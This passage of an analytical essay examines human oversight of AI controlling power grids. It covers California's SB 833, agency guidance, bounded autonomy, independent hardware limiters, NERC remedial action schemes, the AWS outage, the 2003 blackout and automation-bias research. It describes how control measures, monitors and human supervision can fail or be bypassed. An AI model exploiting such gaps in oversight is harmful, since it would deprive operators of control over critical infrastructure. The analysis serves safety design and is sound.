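Human command seems to underlie the other three modes rather than being an alternative to them, because somebody set the goals and limits of even the fully automatic battery. This is true whether or not anyone exercises that command carefully. Sharma and Pursiainen partly allow for this, since they expect operators to combine modes and switch between them. Switching is harder than it appears in the table. Stopping a cascading failure calls for full automation and managing a large blackout calls for human command, but the blackout may begin as the cascade that the automation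 failed to stop. Their framework has people define when a decision must pass to a person, but gives no values for a particular grid.

### Requiring a person's approval

California came close to making human approval the general rule for state agencies. Senate Bill 833, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, would have required a person to monitor an agency's AI in real time wherever it helped run critical infrastructure, and to approve any plan or action the AI proposed before the agency carried it out.

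A good argument for so broad a rule is that an agency that lists the dangerous actions beforehand will probably miss some. The ones it misses are likely to arise in unfamiliar situations, where AI is least reliable. If a person must approve everything, the agency doesn't need a perfect list. At least one trained employee must also review each proposal before it takes effect, so someone can explain the decision afterwards. Oakland Privacy, a group that supported the bill, argued that trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure.

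The bill had to make an exception for speed, and that exception changed between versions. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), an earlier version exempted existing automated systems if a pause for human oversight would destabilise them, but a new controller for grid frequency would have had no exemption, however urgent its task. The July 2025 version also covered new systems. If an agency's oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to an AI system's operation, the agency would review the system's actions periodically instead, though real-time monitoring would still apply.

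That fixed the timing problem but created a loophole. The exception depended on disruption to the AI system, not on danger to the public, and the agency that wanted to use the system would decide whether the exception applied. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis for legislators, welcomed the flexibility. But it also cites a survey in which all 198 state bodies that replied reported using no high-risk automated decision systems, which it calls hard to reconcile with the agencies' wide use of AI. Agencies that classify their own systems this leniently might also often decide that human approval would disrupt them.

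The bill also applied only to state agencies, not to infrastructure in general. It might have covered the traffic signals that California's transport department adjusts with AI in some pilot areas, but not private utilities. It probably would not have covered CAISO, whose outage software the committee mentions, because CAISO is a non-profit corporation.

The Senate passed the bill in June 2025 by 37 votes to 0, according to the legislative record. *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, a press release from McNerney's office, gives the vote as 36 to 0. Industry opponents objected mainly to an incident-reporting duty, which McNerney later removed. An analysis for the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the bill could cost tens of millions of dollars a year across all agencies. The committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, and the two-year session has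 since ended, so the bill has almost certainly failed.

### Keeping AI out of direct control

The guidance published in December 2025 by CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other government agencies places most of its restrictions on the technology. The agencies advise owners and operators to limit how far AI actively controls operational technology without a person in the loop. They are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Safety here means preventing physical harm to people or property, so the advice does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance reports.

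The agencies' reasons are mostly about reliability. Learned models drift and are hard to explain, and a language model can invent a plausible reading. When AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before anyone in the control room notices it.

The alternative to AI is often conventional automation rather than a person, so a plant that already has a predictable controller gives up little by keeping it and using AI as an adviser. The plant can also fall back on that controller, and the agencies recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to its non-AI systems.

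The guidance is advice and does not impose a ban. Where AI does update control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds or separate sensors that bring in a person at certain points. The scope is a little awkward because the agencies focus on machine learning but say that their guidance may also apply to logic-based automation. Applying it literally to protection equipment would put a person in the loop and defeat the equipment's purpose. It makes more sense to apply the limit to learned models and judge conventional automation by its own safety record.

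Caution can also mean losing some benefits of automation. The building software in RAND's simulation cut costs by adjusting heating automatically, and nobody could approve every adjustment. A wrong adjustment makes an office slightly cold, so these adjustments don't need approval under the tests of severity and reversibility.

Later advice is based more closely on the action's risk. In May 2026 CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published guidance on AI agents in general. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) summarises it as advising organisations to require human approval for high-risk actions, give each agent only the access it needs, and introduce agents in phases. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) adds that organisations should start with lower-risk tasks. An owner who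 follows this advice still has to decide which actions are high-risk, and the five tests can help.

### Acting within limits set beforehand

Under bounded autonomy, the machine acts without asking as long as it stays within limits people have already set. Sharma and Pursiainen favour this approach because they think neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough. They read recent ISO work as accepting more autonomy only where people can monitor the machine, interrupt it and take control in time. People also keep authority over decisions with serious consequences.

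Setting a machine's limits in advance is appealing largely because people can do it when they have time to think. A control-room operator at three in the morning may have five minutes to deal with a hundred alarms, while a group that sets limits beforehand can run simulations, ask the neighbouring grid company, and hear from the districts that might lose power. Advance limits also leave fewer decisions for people to approve. A reviewer can study each case when there are ten serious ones a day, but this is hard with hundreds.

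Sharma and Pursiainen's own account of surprise is a problem for this approach. If engineers can't foresee every crisis when they train a model, they can't do so when they write its limits either. Britain's 0.125 Hz per second setting was such a limit. Lindfors's plan to loosen limits as the machine succeeds has a related weakness, because a year of good results in ordinary weather is poor evidence of how the machine will perform in an ice storm.

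One partial solution is to tie the limits to the conditions people considered when setting them. For example, if engineers studied only one outage at a time and two major lines are out, the machine should fall back to a simpler mode with less authority. Someone also has to make sure the machine cannot exceed its limits, which is a separate engineering problem.

### The two cases under each answer

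| | Loss of 1,500 MW | Overloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval (SB 833) | Approval is impossible in 3.2 seconds, so an AI controller could run only under the exception | AI proposes a remedy, and a person has about five minutes to approve it |
| Limited AI control (December 2025 guidance) | Conventional automation responds; AI may help forecast how much reserve to hold | AI advises and a person decides; no language model judges whether the line is safe |
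| Bounded autonomy | The battery responds alone, up to a set power and duration | Software shifts generation alone, up to a set amount; a person decides whether to cut off customers |

All three answers allow an automatic response to the lost power station, but they differ over whether a learned model may control that response. A conventional frequency controller is probably the better choice in this case, because its task is simple and engineers can calculate what it will do.

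The overloaded line is a harder choice. If the control-room operator takes all five minutes to approve the shift in generation, the line returns to its rating at minute 15, just as the limit expires. If software starts the same shift at once, it finishes at minute 10, which leaves the operator five minutes to notice if the shift isn't working and try another remedy. Starting early does little harm because the shift is reversible and nobody loses supply. For this action, bounded autonomy seems safer than prior approval, provided that the engineers studied the line's failure. It would be different if several lines had failed at once, because the software's model of the grid might be wrong.

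With a 150 MW overload, even one minute of deliberation would make the shift finish too late. An operator therefore can't assign a single oversight mode to all line overloads. The mode has to depend on how much time remains, and the rule for choosing it has to exist before the alarm sounds.

Decisions that must be made in about thirty seconds are the awkward cases, because a person has time to press an approval button but hardly any time to check the action. It is more honest to treat these decisions as the machine's and set its limits accordingly. Experiments can test whether people catch errors even when they have longer.

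## Setting the machine's limits and proving they hold

If the machine has to make the thirty-second decisions, people have to rely on its limits. A limit written into the controller's own program can fail along with it. A safer design puts a simple device between the controller and the equipment. The device compares each command with a few fixed limits and blocks or reduces any command that exceeds them. Engineers call this a safety function, and they can check the device thoroughly because it does so little. The controller can be as complicated as its owner likes, as long as it has no other route to the equipment.

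The design depends on keeping the controller and the safety function independent. If both read the same faulty sensor, both will be wrong in the same way. If a vendor can change both in one update, a single mistake can remove the limit and cause the controller to exceed it. Someone other than the controller's designer should also test the safety function, since designers tend to test for the faults they have already thought of.

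### A battery with two limits

Suppose a grid company owns a large battery and lets a learned controller decide how much power it delivers. After studying the local lines, the company's engineers set two limits. The battery may deliver or absorb no more than 20 MW, and its output may change by no more than 2 MW per second. A separate limiter applies both limits ten times a second, so each step can change the output by at most 0.2 MW. For an increase in output, the calculation is:

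Target = the smaller of the requested output and 20 MW

Next output = present output + the smaller of (target − present output) and 0.2 MW

The battery is delivering 5 MW when the controller requests 35 MW. The limiter cuts the request to 20 MW, so output has to rise by 15 MW. At 2 MW per second, that takes 7.5 seconds, or 75 steps. Without the limiter, the battery might reach 35 MW almost at once and overload a line.

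| Error | What the limiter does |
|---|---|
| The controller confuses kilowatts with megawatts and requests 15,000 MW | Cuts the request to 20 MW |
| The controller switches between 0 and 20 MW every second | Holds the swings to 2 MW |
| The controller swings slowly between absorbing and delivering 20 MW | Nothing, if each full cycle takes 40 seconds or more |
| The controller delivers 15 MW into a line that is already full | Nothing |
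| The controller does not respond when the grid needs power | Nothing |
| The output meter reads too low | Nothing, unless the limiter has its own meter |

The second and third rows follow from the same arithmetic. In a cycle lasting T seconds, the output can rise for half the time, so it can rise by at most 2 × T/2 = T megawatts. A five-second cycle can therefore swing by at most 5 MW, while a 40-second cycle can use the battery's whole range. Because the limiter only turns a fast, violent error into a slow one, it helps only if something else detects the error.

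The limits also restrict correct commands. In the earlier example of a lost power station, the frequency would fall by 1 Hz in about 3.2 seconds. In that time this battery could add only 6.4 MW, although it has 15 MW to spare. The engineers could let its output rise faster whenever the limiter's own measurement shows a low frequency. That would make the battery much more useful in an emergency, but each exception makes the limiter depend on another sensor and adds another rule for the engineers to test.

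Designers also have to choose whether to reduce a command that exceeds a limit or reject it. A controller that requests 35 MW from a battery with a 20 MW cap is probably faulty, and reducing the request to 20 MW would still run the battery at full output on that controller's instructions. It would be better to record the request and, if it happens again, switch to a fallback such as a conventional controller.

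### Two ISO documents on safety and control

Two 2024 documents, published jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, deal with this kind of design. Both have less standing than a full international standard. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI and functional safety, the engineering of equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. Sharma and Pursiainen summarise its focus as whether the whole system performs safely. They describe non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment as one means of achieving this, and the battery's limiter is such a function.

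With this approach, engineers need to show that no request above 20 MW gets through and that the grid can tolerate anything the battery does within that limit. The second task is probably harder, because it requires studies of the grid and has little to do with the limiter. Engineers no longer need to predict what the model will request in every state of the grid.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification, covers controllability. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it emphasises observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty, and verification that the system really is controllable. Each of these has a fairly concrete meaning for the battery:

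- Observability means that someone outside the controller can tell what it is doing. A log of the requested, permitted and measured output would show the 35 MW request even though the battery never exceeded 20 MW.
- Transfer of control means handing the battery to a person or another controller. If it is delivering 18 MW and the fallback starts from zero, the handover itself disturbs the grid.
- Reaction to uncertainty is what happens when a reading is missing or implausible. The battery might hold its output for ten seconds and then reduce it gradually.
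- Verification means testing all this on the installed battery, for example by unplugging the controller during a quiet hour.

Control-room staff also have practical reasons to want a way to take over. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists six attributes a new tool needs before staff will accept it. One is that users can take manual control if the tool malfunctions. The list comes from the team's decades of control-room experience, not from a survey.

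Sharma and Pursiainen explain that under the EU's AI Act, human oversight measures for high-risk systems include, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. A limiter on separate hardware fits that description much better than an instruction in a model's prompt.

### Remedial action schemes as a precedent

Power grids already have automatic systems, which engineers call remedial action schemes, that can take drastic action without human approval. The official definition, which the US energy regulator FERC repeats in its rule on the subject, covers schemes that detect predetermined conditions and automatically take corrective action, such as reducing or disconnecting generation, cutting off customers, or rerouting power.

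Suppose two lines carry power from a remote group of power stations. If both fail, the remaining lines will overload within seconds. A scheme monitors the two lines and disconnects a 500 MW station as soon as both are out. Its logic is simple, but it can do a lot of damage if it acts at the wrong time. If a relay (a device that detects a fault and opens a switch) breaks and disconnects the station while both lines are healthy, the grid loses 500 MW unnecessarily.

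NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets out the standard for such schemes, PRC-012-2, which divides the work between three parties.

| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the design | Owner | Before the scheme enters service, changes its function or retires |
| Review the design and approve it | Reliability coordinator | Review within four months, unless both agree on another schedule |
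| Evaluate the scheme again | Planning coordinator, which studies the area's grid over the longer term | At least every five years |
| Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate | Owner | Within 120 days, unless both agree on another schedule |
| Test that the scheme works | Owner | At least every six years, or every twelve for a scheme of limited impact |

The owner may be a transmission owner, a generator owner or a distribution provider, and several companies can each own part of one scheme. If a review, a test or an actual operation reveals a deficiency, the owner has six months to help develop a plan to correct it and must then carry out the plan.

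The rule about misfires is the most useful part for anyone setting limits on AI. If a malfunction in one component sets off the scheme, the grid must remain stable without cascading failures, and equipment and voltages must stay within their limits. In the example, the planning coordinator would have to show that the grid can lose the 500 MW station at any time. The scheme must also still work when needed if one component fails, which in practice often means installing duplicates. Schemes of limited impact are exempt from both tests, but only if neither a misfire nor a failure to act could cause or contribute to a cascading failure or instability.

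These tests concern broken components. If an engineer copies a wrong setting into both duplicates, no component has broken, so the review or the functional test has to find the mistake. The owner's analysis after each operation gives another chance to find it. That analysis must establish whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had any unintended effect.

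The reliability coordinator is the reviewer partly because it is independent. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2015), an early draft of the standard, explains that this choice minimises conflicts of interest that could arise from business relationships among the owner, the planners and others involved. The coordinator may have a third party do the review but remains responsible for meeting the requirement.

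NERC's board adopted the first version of the rule in 2005, but FERC did not approve an enforceable version, PRC-012-2, until September 2017. According to Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, FERC called the first version and two related standards "fill in the blank" and objected that they gave duties to inappropriate regional bodies. A general duty to "ensure appropriate safeguards" for AI is likely to meet the same objection today, because it doesn't say what to do or who has to do it.

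### Why learned controllers are harder to certify

PRC-012-2 relies on a reviewer being able to read a scheme's conditions and actions. An owner who changes the logic for any reason other than to correct an existing error must get the scheme approved again. Retraining a learned controller changes its logic almost by definition. If engineers retrained a model every month and each review took four months, several newer versions would exist before reviewers approved the first.

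Frequent model updates may also make it hard to meet NERC's cybersecurity standards. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) notes that any system with access to the high-voltage grid's important computers must meet strict requirements on access, change management and vulnerability checks.

Freezing the model between reviews would solve the paperwork problem, but the grid would keep changing and the model would become outdated, much as Britain's old disconnection setting did. An owner therefore has to choose between a model that changes without review and one that goes out of date. An independent limiter makes either choice safer, but it does not ensure that the model still makes good decisions within the limits it enforces.

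Engineers also learn less from testing a learned controller than from testing a limiter. They can test the battery's limiter just below 20 MW, at 20 MW and just above it, then with a negative value and with no value. Because the rule is fixed and simple, these few tests cover most of what can happen. A neural network may respond well in two situations and badly in a third that looks like a mixture of both.

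Testing helps, but showing that failures are rare takes many tests. Suppose a learned controller handles all 3,000 disturbances in a simulation. A controller with failure rate p would pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000. Passing all 3,000 therefore supports the claim, at the usual 95% confidence, that the controller fails less than once in 1,000 disturbances. On a grid with 200 disturbances a year, it could still fail about once every five years. Supporting a limit of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

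A computer can run that many simulations, but the calculation assumes that the simulated disturbances resemble the real ones, so the result doesn't cover an ice storm that the simulator leaves out. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts after each retraining, because the engineers tested the earlier model.

Generative models, which produce text or images, pose further problems because a language model produces a plausible continuation of its input, while a grid controller has to produce commands that the equipment can physically carry out. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic constraints, such as a required tone or category, from structural ones, such as the capacity of a line. Breaking a structural constraint results in an impossible or unsafe action, rather than just a poorer answer as with a semantic one. The paper warns that a prompt cannot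 enforce a structural constraint and that penalizing violations during training only discourages them.

Dai and colleagues also point out that a physical system must stay within its limits throughout, not just at the end. In the battery example, a plan that ends at an acceptable 15 MW could still pass through 30 MW, so the limiter has to check every step.

Regulators and the industry are only starting to agree on what evidence a learned system needs. EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power, an initiative with more than 25 founding members, to produce a risk framework covering failure modes and levels of autonomy, templates for evidence from suppliers and users, and an open-source assessment tool. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has proposed good-practice guidance in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. Such guidance is a weaker requirement than the approval a remedial action scheme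 needs.

### Assured autonomy and AAIGF-E

Dai and colleagues, who work in operations research (the mathematics of planning and running complex systems), argue that a machine needs more structure as it gains autonomy, which they call the autonomy paradox. If a machine only gives advice, having a person check its answers can be enough, but a machine that acts alone needs hard constraints, stress tests, monitoring and a fallback. They call autonomy with these guarantees "assured autonomy."

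Their framework describes a machine's autonomy along six dimensions, including the range of actions it may take, how quickly it acts, who can override it and how tight its limits are. It also requires five properties of the system in operation: its actions must be feasible, it must cope with changed conditions, and people must be able to detect problems, recover from them and audit what happened. Autonomy may increase only when each property has a measurable signal, a response decided in advance and a named person or team to handle the problem. For the battery, the signal could be repeated requests above 20 MW and the response could be the switch to a conventional controller, with a named person responsible for handling the problem.

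Dai and colleagues favour a particular type of generative model for this work. In a flow-based model, chance enters only through the starting point, and a fixed equation determines everything after that:

dX/dt = v(X, t)

X is the state of the generated plan or scenario, t is a step in its generation, and v is a function that the model learns from data. With the same starting point and the same v, a flow-based model produces the same result, so an investigator can replay a decision, although this does not ensure that the decision was good. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise, usually add new randomness along the way and are harder to trace. Dai and colleagues present flow-based models as a design pattern and do not claim that they perform better.

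For stress tests, they borrow from game theory. A planner chooses the action x with the lowest expected loss under the worst set of probabilities that it considers plausible:

choose x to minimise [the largest expected loss over all P in the plausible set]

P is one assignment of probabilities to events such as storms. Suppose battery plan A costs 1 unit on an ordinary day and 100 in an ice storm, while plan B costs 3 and 10. If the chance of a storm on a given day is 1%, plan A has an expected cost of 1.99 and plan B of 3.07, so A looks better. If the chance could be as high as 5%, the worst-case expected costs are 5.95 for A and 3.35 for B, so the planner picks B. The planner switches from A to B when the highest plausible chance of a storm exceeds about 2.2%. The method makes the planner's caution explicit, but someone still has to decide whether 5% belongs in the plausible set, and the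 set doesn't account for events that nobody thought of.

*Assured Autonomy* describes itself as conceptual and design-oriented, and it offers an argument and a research agenda. One of its examples is a Waymo recall over software that could let driverless cars pass stopped school buses, which shows that rare failures survive extensive engineering. Another is a laboratory study from late 2025 in which AI agents ran the Beer Game, a supply-chain exercise, at lower total cost than human teams. Neither example tests whether the proposed framework would make a power grid safer. Dai and colleagues also cite the researcher Cummings, who takes the stricter view that generative AI is "simply too dangerous" for safety-critical systems. The practical disagreement is over whether a limiter and a fallback can contain a model whose failures nobody can predict. They probably can for the battery, because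 20 MW is harmless on most large grids. They would be much less convincing for a controller whose permitted actions include ones that could black out a city.

The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) starts from compliance. Rana, who wrote the framework, describes it in *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure* as 111 controls (safeguards that a company can put in place and an auditor can check) in 11 risk domains. It is meant to supplement NERC's cybersecurity standards, and it links its controls to those standards and four other sets of guidance. Rana argues that no mandatory standard governs drift detection, model integrity, attacks on models, or the influence of model output on control-room operators.

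A utility's compliance staff can assign each item on a list of this kind to someone, and an auditor can find the missing ones, which would be harder with a general theory. But a utility could complete all 111 items and still set a 20 MW limit for a line that can carry only 15. A checklist can require the engineering studies that determine the limit, but it can't replace them.

The evidence for AAIGF-E is also thinner. Rana posted the framework in April 2026 on SSRN, where researchers often share papers before peer review. A second paper, posted in May, compares it with NERC's standards to find gaps. That comparison can show that the framework covers subjects the standards omit, but not that utilities using it have fewer failures. Rana sells advice on AI governance and offers pilot assessments, which gives him an interest in the framework's adoption. He reports no results from a pilot.

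A utility could reasonably use both, with Dai and colleagues' approach to design the limits and a checklist like Rana's to check that they are maintained. For now, PRC-012-2 seems the better model for a regulator, because it already names the reviewer and specifies what a misfire must not cause.

### How two automatic processes brought down part of Amazon's cloud

Processes can each follow their own rules and still fail in combination, even when one company owns them all, as happened at AWS in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to software that maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up these addresses in DNS, the internet's directory, and cannot make new connections without them.

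One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan listing which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently of each other, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. After finishing, it deleted plans that were much older. The failure then took four steps:

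1. One Enactor passed its check and began applying a plan, but ran unusually slowly.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its own old one. Its check had been correct at the time but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the plan in use.

DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia no longer pointed to any server, and the inconsistent records prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan. Engineers identified the source 50 minutes into the outage and restored the records about two hours and 40 minutes in. Related problems lasted until the following afternoon, about 14 and a half hours after the outage began.

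Both rules were sensible, and the extra Enactors were meant to make the system more reliable, but AWS had no effective limit on the result. Blocking any change that would empty an address record in use would probably have stopped the fourth step. It would not have stopped the third, so some traffic might have gone to outdated addresses, which is usually a smaller problem than having none. The battery's limiter works on the same principle, checking the output at every step regardless of how the controller produced it.

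Later that morning, a safety function made matters worse. AWS automatically tests its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and takes faulty ones out of service. Some new servers had not yet received their network settings, so healthy equipment failed the test. The system removed it, returned it when the next test succeeded, and removed it again. This overloaded the testing system and triggered more automatic removals. Engineers brought the healthy equipment back by turning off automatic removal.

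AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in this way. This limits the safety function itself, and the misfire rule for remedial action schemes has the same purpose. A device that can disconnect equipment to protect a system needs a limit on how much it can disconnect by mistake.

Another safeguard failed because its designers hadn't planned for the fault that occurred. AWS's customer support site was meant to bypass an account-checking system if it failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users. The battery's limiter could have the same weakness if its engineers plan for a dead meter but not for one that reads 4 MW when the output is 18 MW.

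PRC-012-2 requires the planning coordinator to check every five years that a scheme avoids harmful interactions with other schemes and with protection and control systems. A similar check might have caught the conflict between the Enactors, but only if someone had considered what would happen when one ran very late. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It could decide this alone because it owned every copy, but one company rarely owns all the controllers on a power grid.

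## Making human supervision and takeover work

During the AWS outage, engineers noticed that an automatic function was removing healthy servers, worked out why, and turned it off. Plans for automated infrastructure often count on someone in a control room doing the same. Whether they can depends mostly on what the company has provided beforehand.

### What a supervisor needs

Many policies call for human oversight of AI without saying what it consists of. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), a group of 20 researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, define it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. This definition covers both control and oversight, which Manheim and Homewood treat separately. Gaube and Langer's group judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe,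 so a person's presence alone is not enough.

In their framework, monitoring works only if the supervisor receives the right information in time, notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the supervisor needs permission, skill and willingness to act, as well as an available action that would help. For a control room, these conditions translate into five needs, which the earlier example of the overloaded power line illustrates.

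| Need | Question to ask about the overloaded line |
|---|---|
| Information | Does the screen show the line's present load and what the software has already ordered? |
| Understanding | Can the person on duty tell a bad plan from a good but unusual one? |
| Time | How many minutes remain once the remedy's own ten minutes are taken off? |
| Authority | May that person cut off customers without first reaching a manager? |
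| Means | Does the stop command still work if the software's server has crashed? |

A supervisor needs all five at once. If a company meets each need 90% of the time and the failures are independent, all five are met only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Real failures often occur together, since the fault that freezes the screen may also disable the stop command. Because of this overlap, the true figure is probably higher than 59%, though it cannot exceed 90%. A company that improves only its displays may gain very little.

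A supervisor's willingness to intervene is easy to overlook. Someone who will have to explain why 50,000 people lost power may well wait for one more reading before acting. Gaube and colleagues also tried their framework on four uses of AI, and in the hiring example they found a risk that two designated supervisors would each leave the problem to the other. One of the four uses was air traffic control, but none was a power grid. The exercise showed that the framework helps people find gaps on paper, but not that it prevents accidents.

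### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a local problem in Ohio grew into the largest power failure North America had seen. FirstEnergy, the utility at the centre of it, had trained people on duty and a working remote-control system, but its alarm program had frozen and nobody in the control room knew. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute.

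| Time | What happened | What the control room knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived, and the alarm program stalled soon after | Nothing |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line disconnected and reconnected | No alarm; a neighbouring utility telephoned at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms failed, and a backup took over | Nothing; the system paged the IT staff |
| 14:54 | The backup failed too | Nothing from the IT staff, who had received another page |
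| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line disconnected | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The IT staff restarted the main server and believed they had fixed it | The alarms were still frozen |
| About 15:46 | FirstEnergy and its neighbours began to realise the danger | Conflicting reports by telephone |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line failed and the uncontrolled cascade began | |

The alarm fault therefore hid the grid's condition for about an hour and 50 minutes before the cascade. The fault was misleading because a silent alarm panel looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarms have failed. Several paper charts went flat when the servers failed, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. Screens that normally refreshed every few seconds sometimes took 59 seconds. When outsiders phoned with correct information, the control-room operators discounted it because it conflicted with their own outdated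 picture of the grid.

They could still have done a good deal, because valid measurements kept arriving from the grid and the remote controls still worked. If they had known about the alarms, they could have gone through the displays by hand, though this is slow and tedious. They could also have run a contingency analysis, which simulates the failure of one more line or power station. After 15:05, it would have shown that such a failure could push lines beyond their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy did not routinely run these studies and did not run one that afternoon.

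The last remedy was to cut off some customers. The Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider outage by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the Task Force's interim report, says that by 15:46 it may already have been too late. That left roughly 40 minutes to act after the Harding-Chamberlin failure, though the rules then in force gave a company at most 30 minutes to get back within safe limits. Either limit was much longer than the five minutes available in the invented line overload, but the control room lacked the information to use the time.

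MISO, the area's reliability coordinator, was a second layer of supervision and should have caught the problem, but it failed at the same time for unrelated reasons. It had software that estimated the state of the whole regional grid every five minutes. An analyst switched off the software's automatic trigger to fix an error, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. Further data problems kept the software from working properly until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

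One cheap safeguard FirstEnergy lacked was an alarm to report that the alarm system had stopped. A program that sent the system a test signal every minute and sounded a horn when it got no answer would have alerted the control room by about 14:16. Requiring IT staff to phone the control room whenever a server failed would have cost even less.

### Why better automation can make supervision harder

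Twenty years before the blackout, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) who notices when an alarm system is not working properly. She studied mainly factories and other process plants, and most discussion of the subject still builds on her short paper.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. People are left to watch the machine and do the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are likely to be difficult and unusual, and the people who must do them lose skill because they no longer practise on the easy ones. Someone out of practice tends to overshoot and then overcorrect, where an experienced person would adjust the process with a few smooth actions. People usually take over because something is already wrong,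 which is when they need more skill than usual.

Operators who only monitor a plant also lose track of its current state. Bainbridge notes that people about to control a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has only been watching and suddenly has to take over must act on minimal information.

People are bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than a person, the person also has no obvious standard for judging whether a particular decision is right.

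She concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in. Staff at a plant with frequent alarms get practice every day. Companies tend to buy automation partly to save on staff, and spending more on training reduces that saving. Even so, a system's good record cannot justify cutting the training of the people who back it up.

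The argument was about conventional automation, but parts of it seem stronger for learned models. A control-room operator who understands a fixed rule can at least predict what the controller should do next. Gaube and colleagues add that an AI system's warning signs may be probabilistic, change over time or show up only across many decisions, so the supervisor needs new technical skills as well as the old ones.

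### Evidence from experiments

People who work with a usually reliable system tend to accept its wrong answers and overlook problems it missed, which psychologists call automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator research in which error rates reached about 55% even though pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake. This suggests that the problem can be large among professionals, but the article names no particular study, so the figure should not be used in calculations for a control room.

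An aid can also make things worse when people don't trust it. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance fell with computer assistance, because people still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Swissgrid's staff may have had a similar reason for ignoring the Optimizer while it only gave advice.

Adding explanations is a popular remedy, with mixed results. Gaube and colleagues cite an experiment by Cecil and colleagues (2024) in which explanations did not reduce the damage from incorrect AI advice in a personnel-selection task. In another experiment they cite, non-specialist physicians reading X-rays benefited from correct advice with explanations. The two results are compatible because an explanation can make any advice more persuasive, including bad advice, and a supervisor needs help mainly when the advice is wrong.

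The evidence on skill loss comes largely from outside infrastructure. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists at several centres who had worked with AI. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could account for part of any decline in skill. A control-room operator's skills may not fade at the same speed as a doctor's, but Bainbridge's mechanism, less practice, applies to both.

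Control-room experiments are fewer and smaller. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes one with 92 participants in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They were split into four groups of 23 with different levels of support, from a basic alarm system to AI advice. At the usual statistical thresholds, comparing two groups of this size can reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The participants' average age was 25 and only some knew control-room work, so the design is better suited to testing displays and alarms than to studying how years of monitoring an automated system affect an expert.

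Research on human supervision of automated power grids has barely begun. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, devised a way to test a neural network that recommends actions to grid staff. They record how long the person takes, how drastic the actions are, how far the grid remains outside its limits, and the person's trust and mental workload. The method is good, but they had tried it on only one pilot participant. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". Its example, the GridOptions tool, offers several plans for relieving congestion and leaves the person in full control.

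The research gives good reason to expect that supervisors will miss errors, but it can't be used to predict how many they will miss in a particular control room. A company that relies on human approval should measure this itself, for instance by inserting known errors into a training simulator and counting how many its staff reject.

### Reviewing 10,000 actions a day

Even a supervisor with good information and fresh skills can review only a limited number of actions. Suppose a company's software proposes 10,000 actions a day, and a person must approve each one. At 20 seconds per action, the reviews would take about 56 hours, which is seven hours without a pause for each of eight people.

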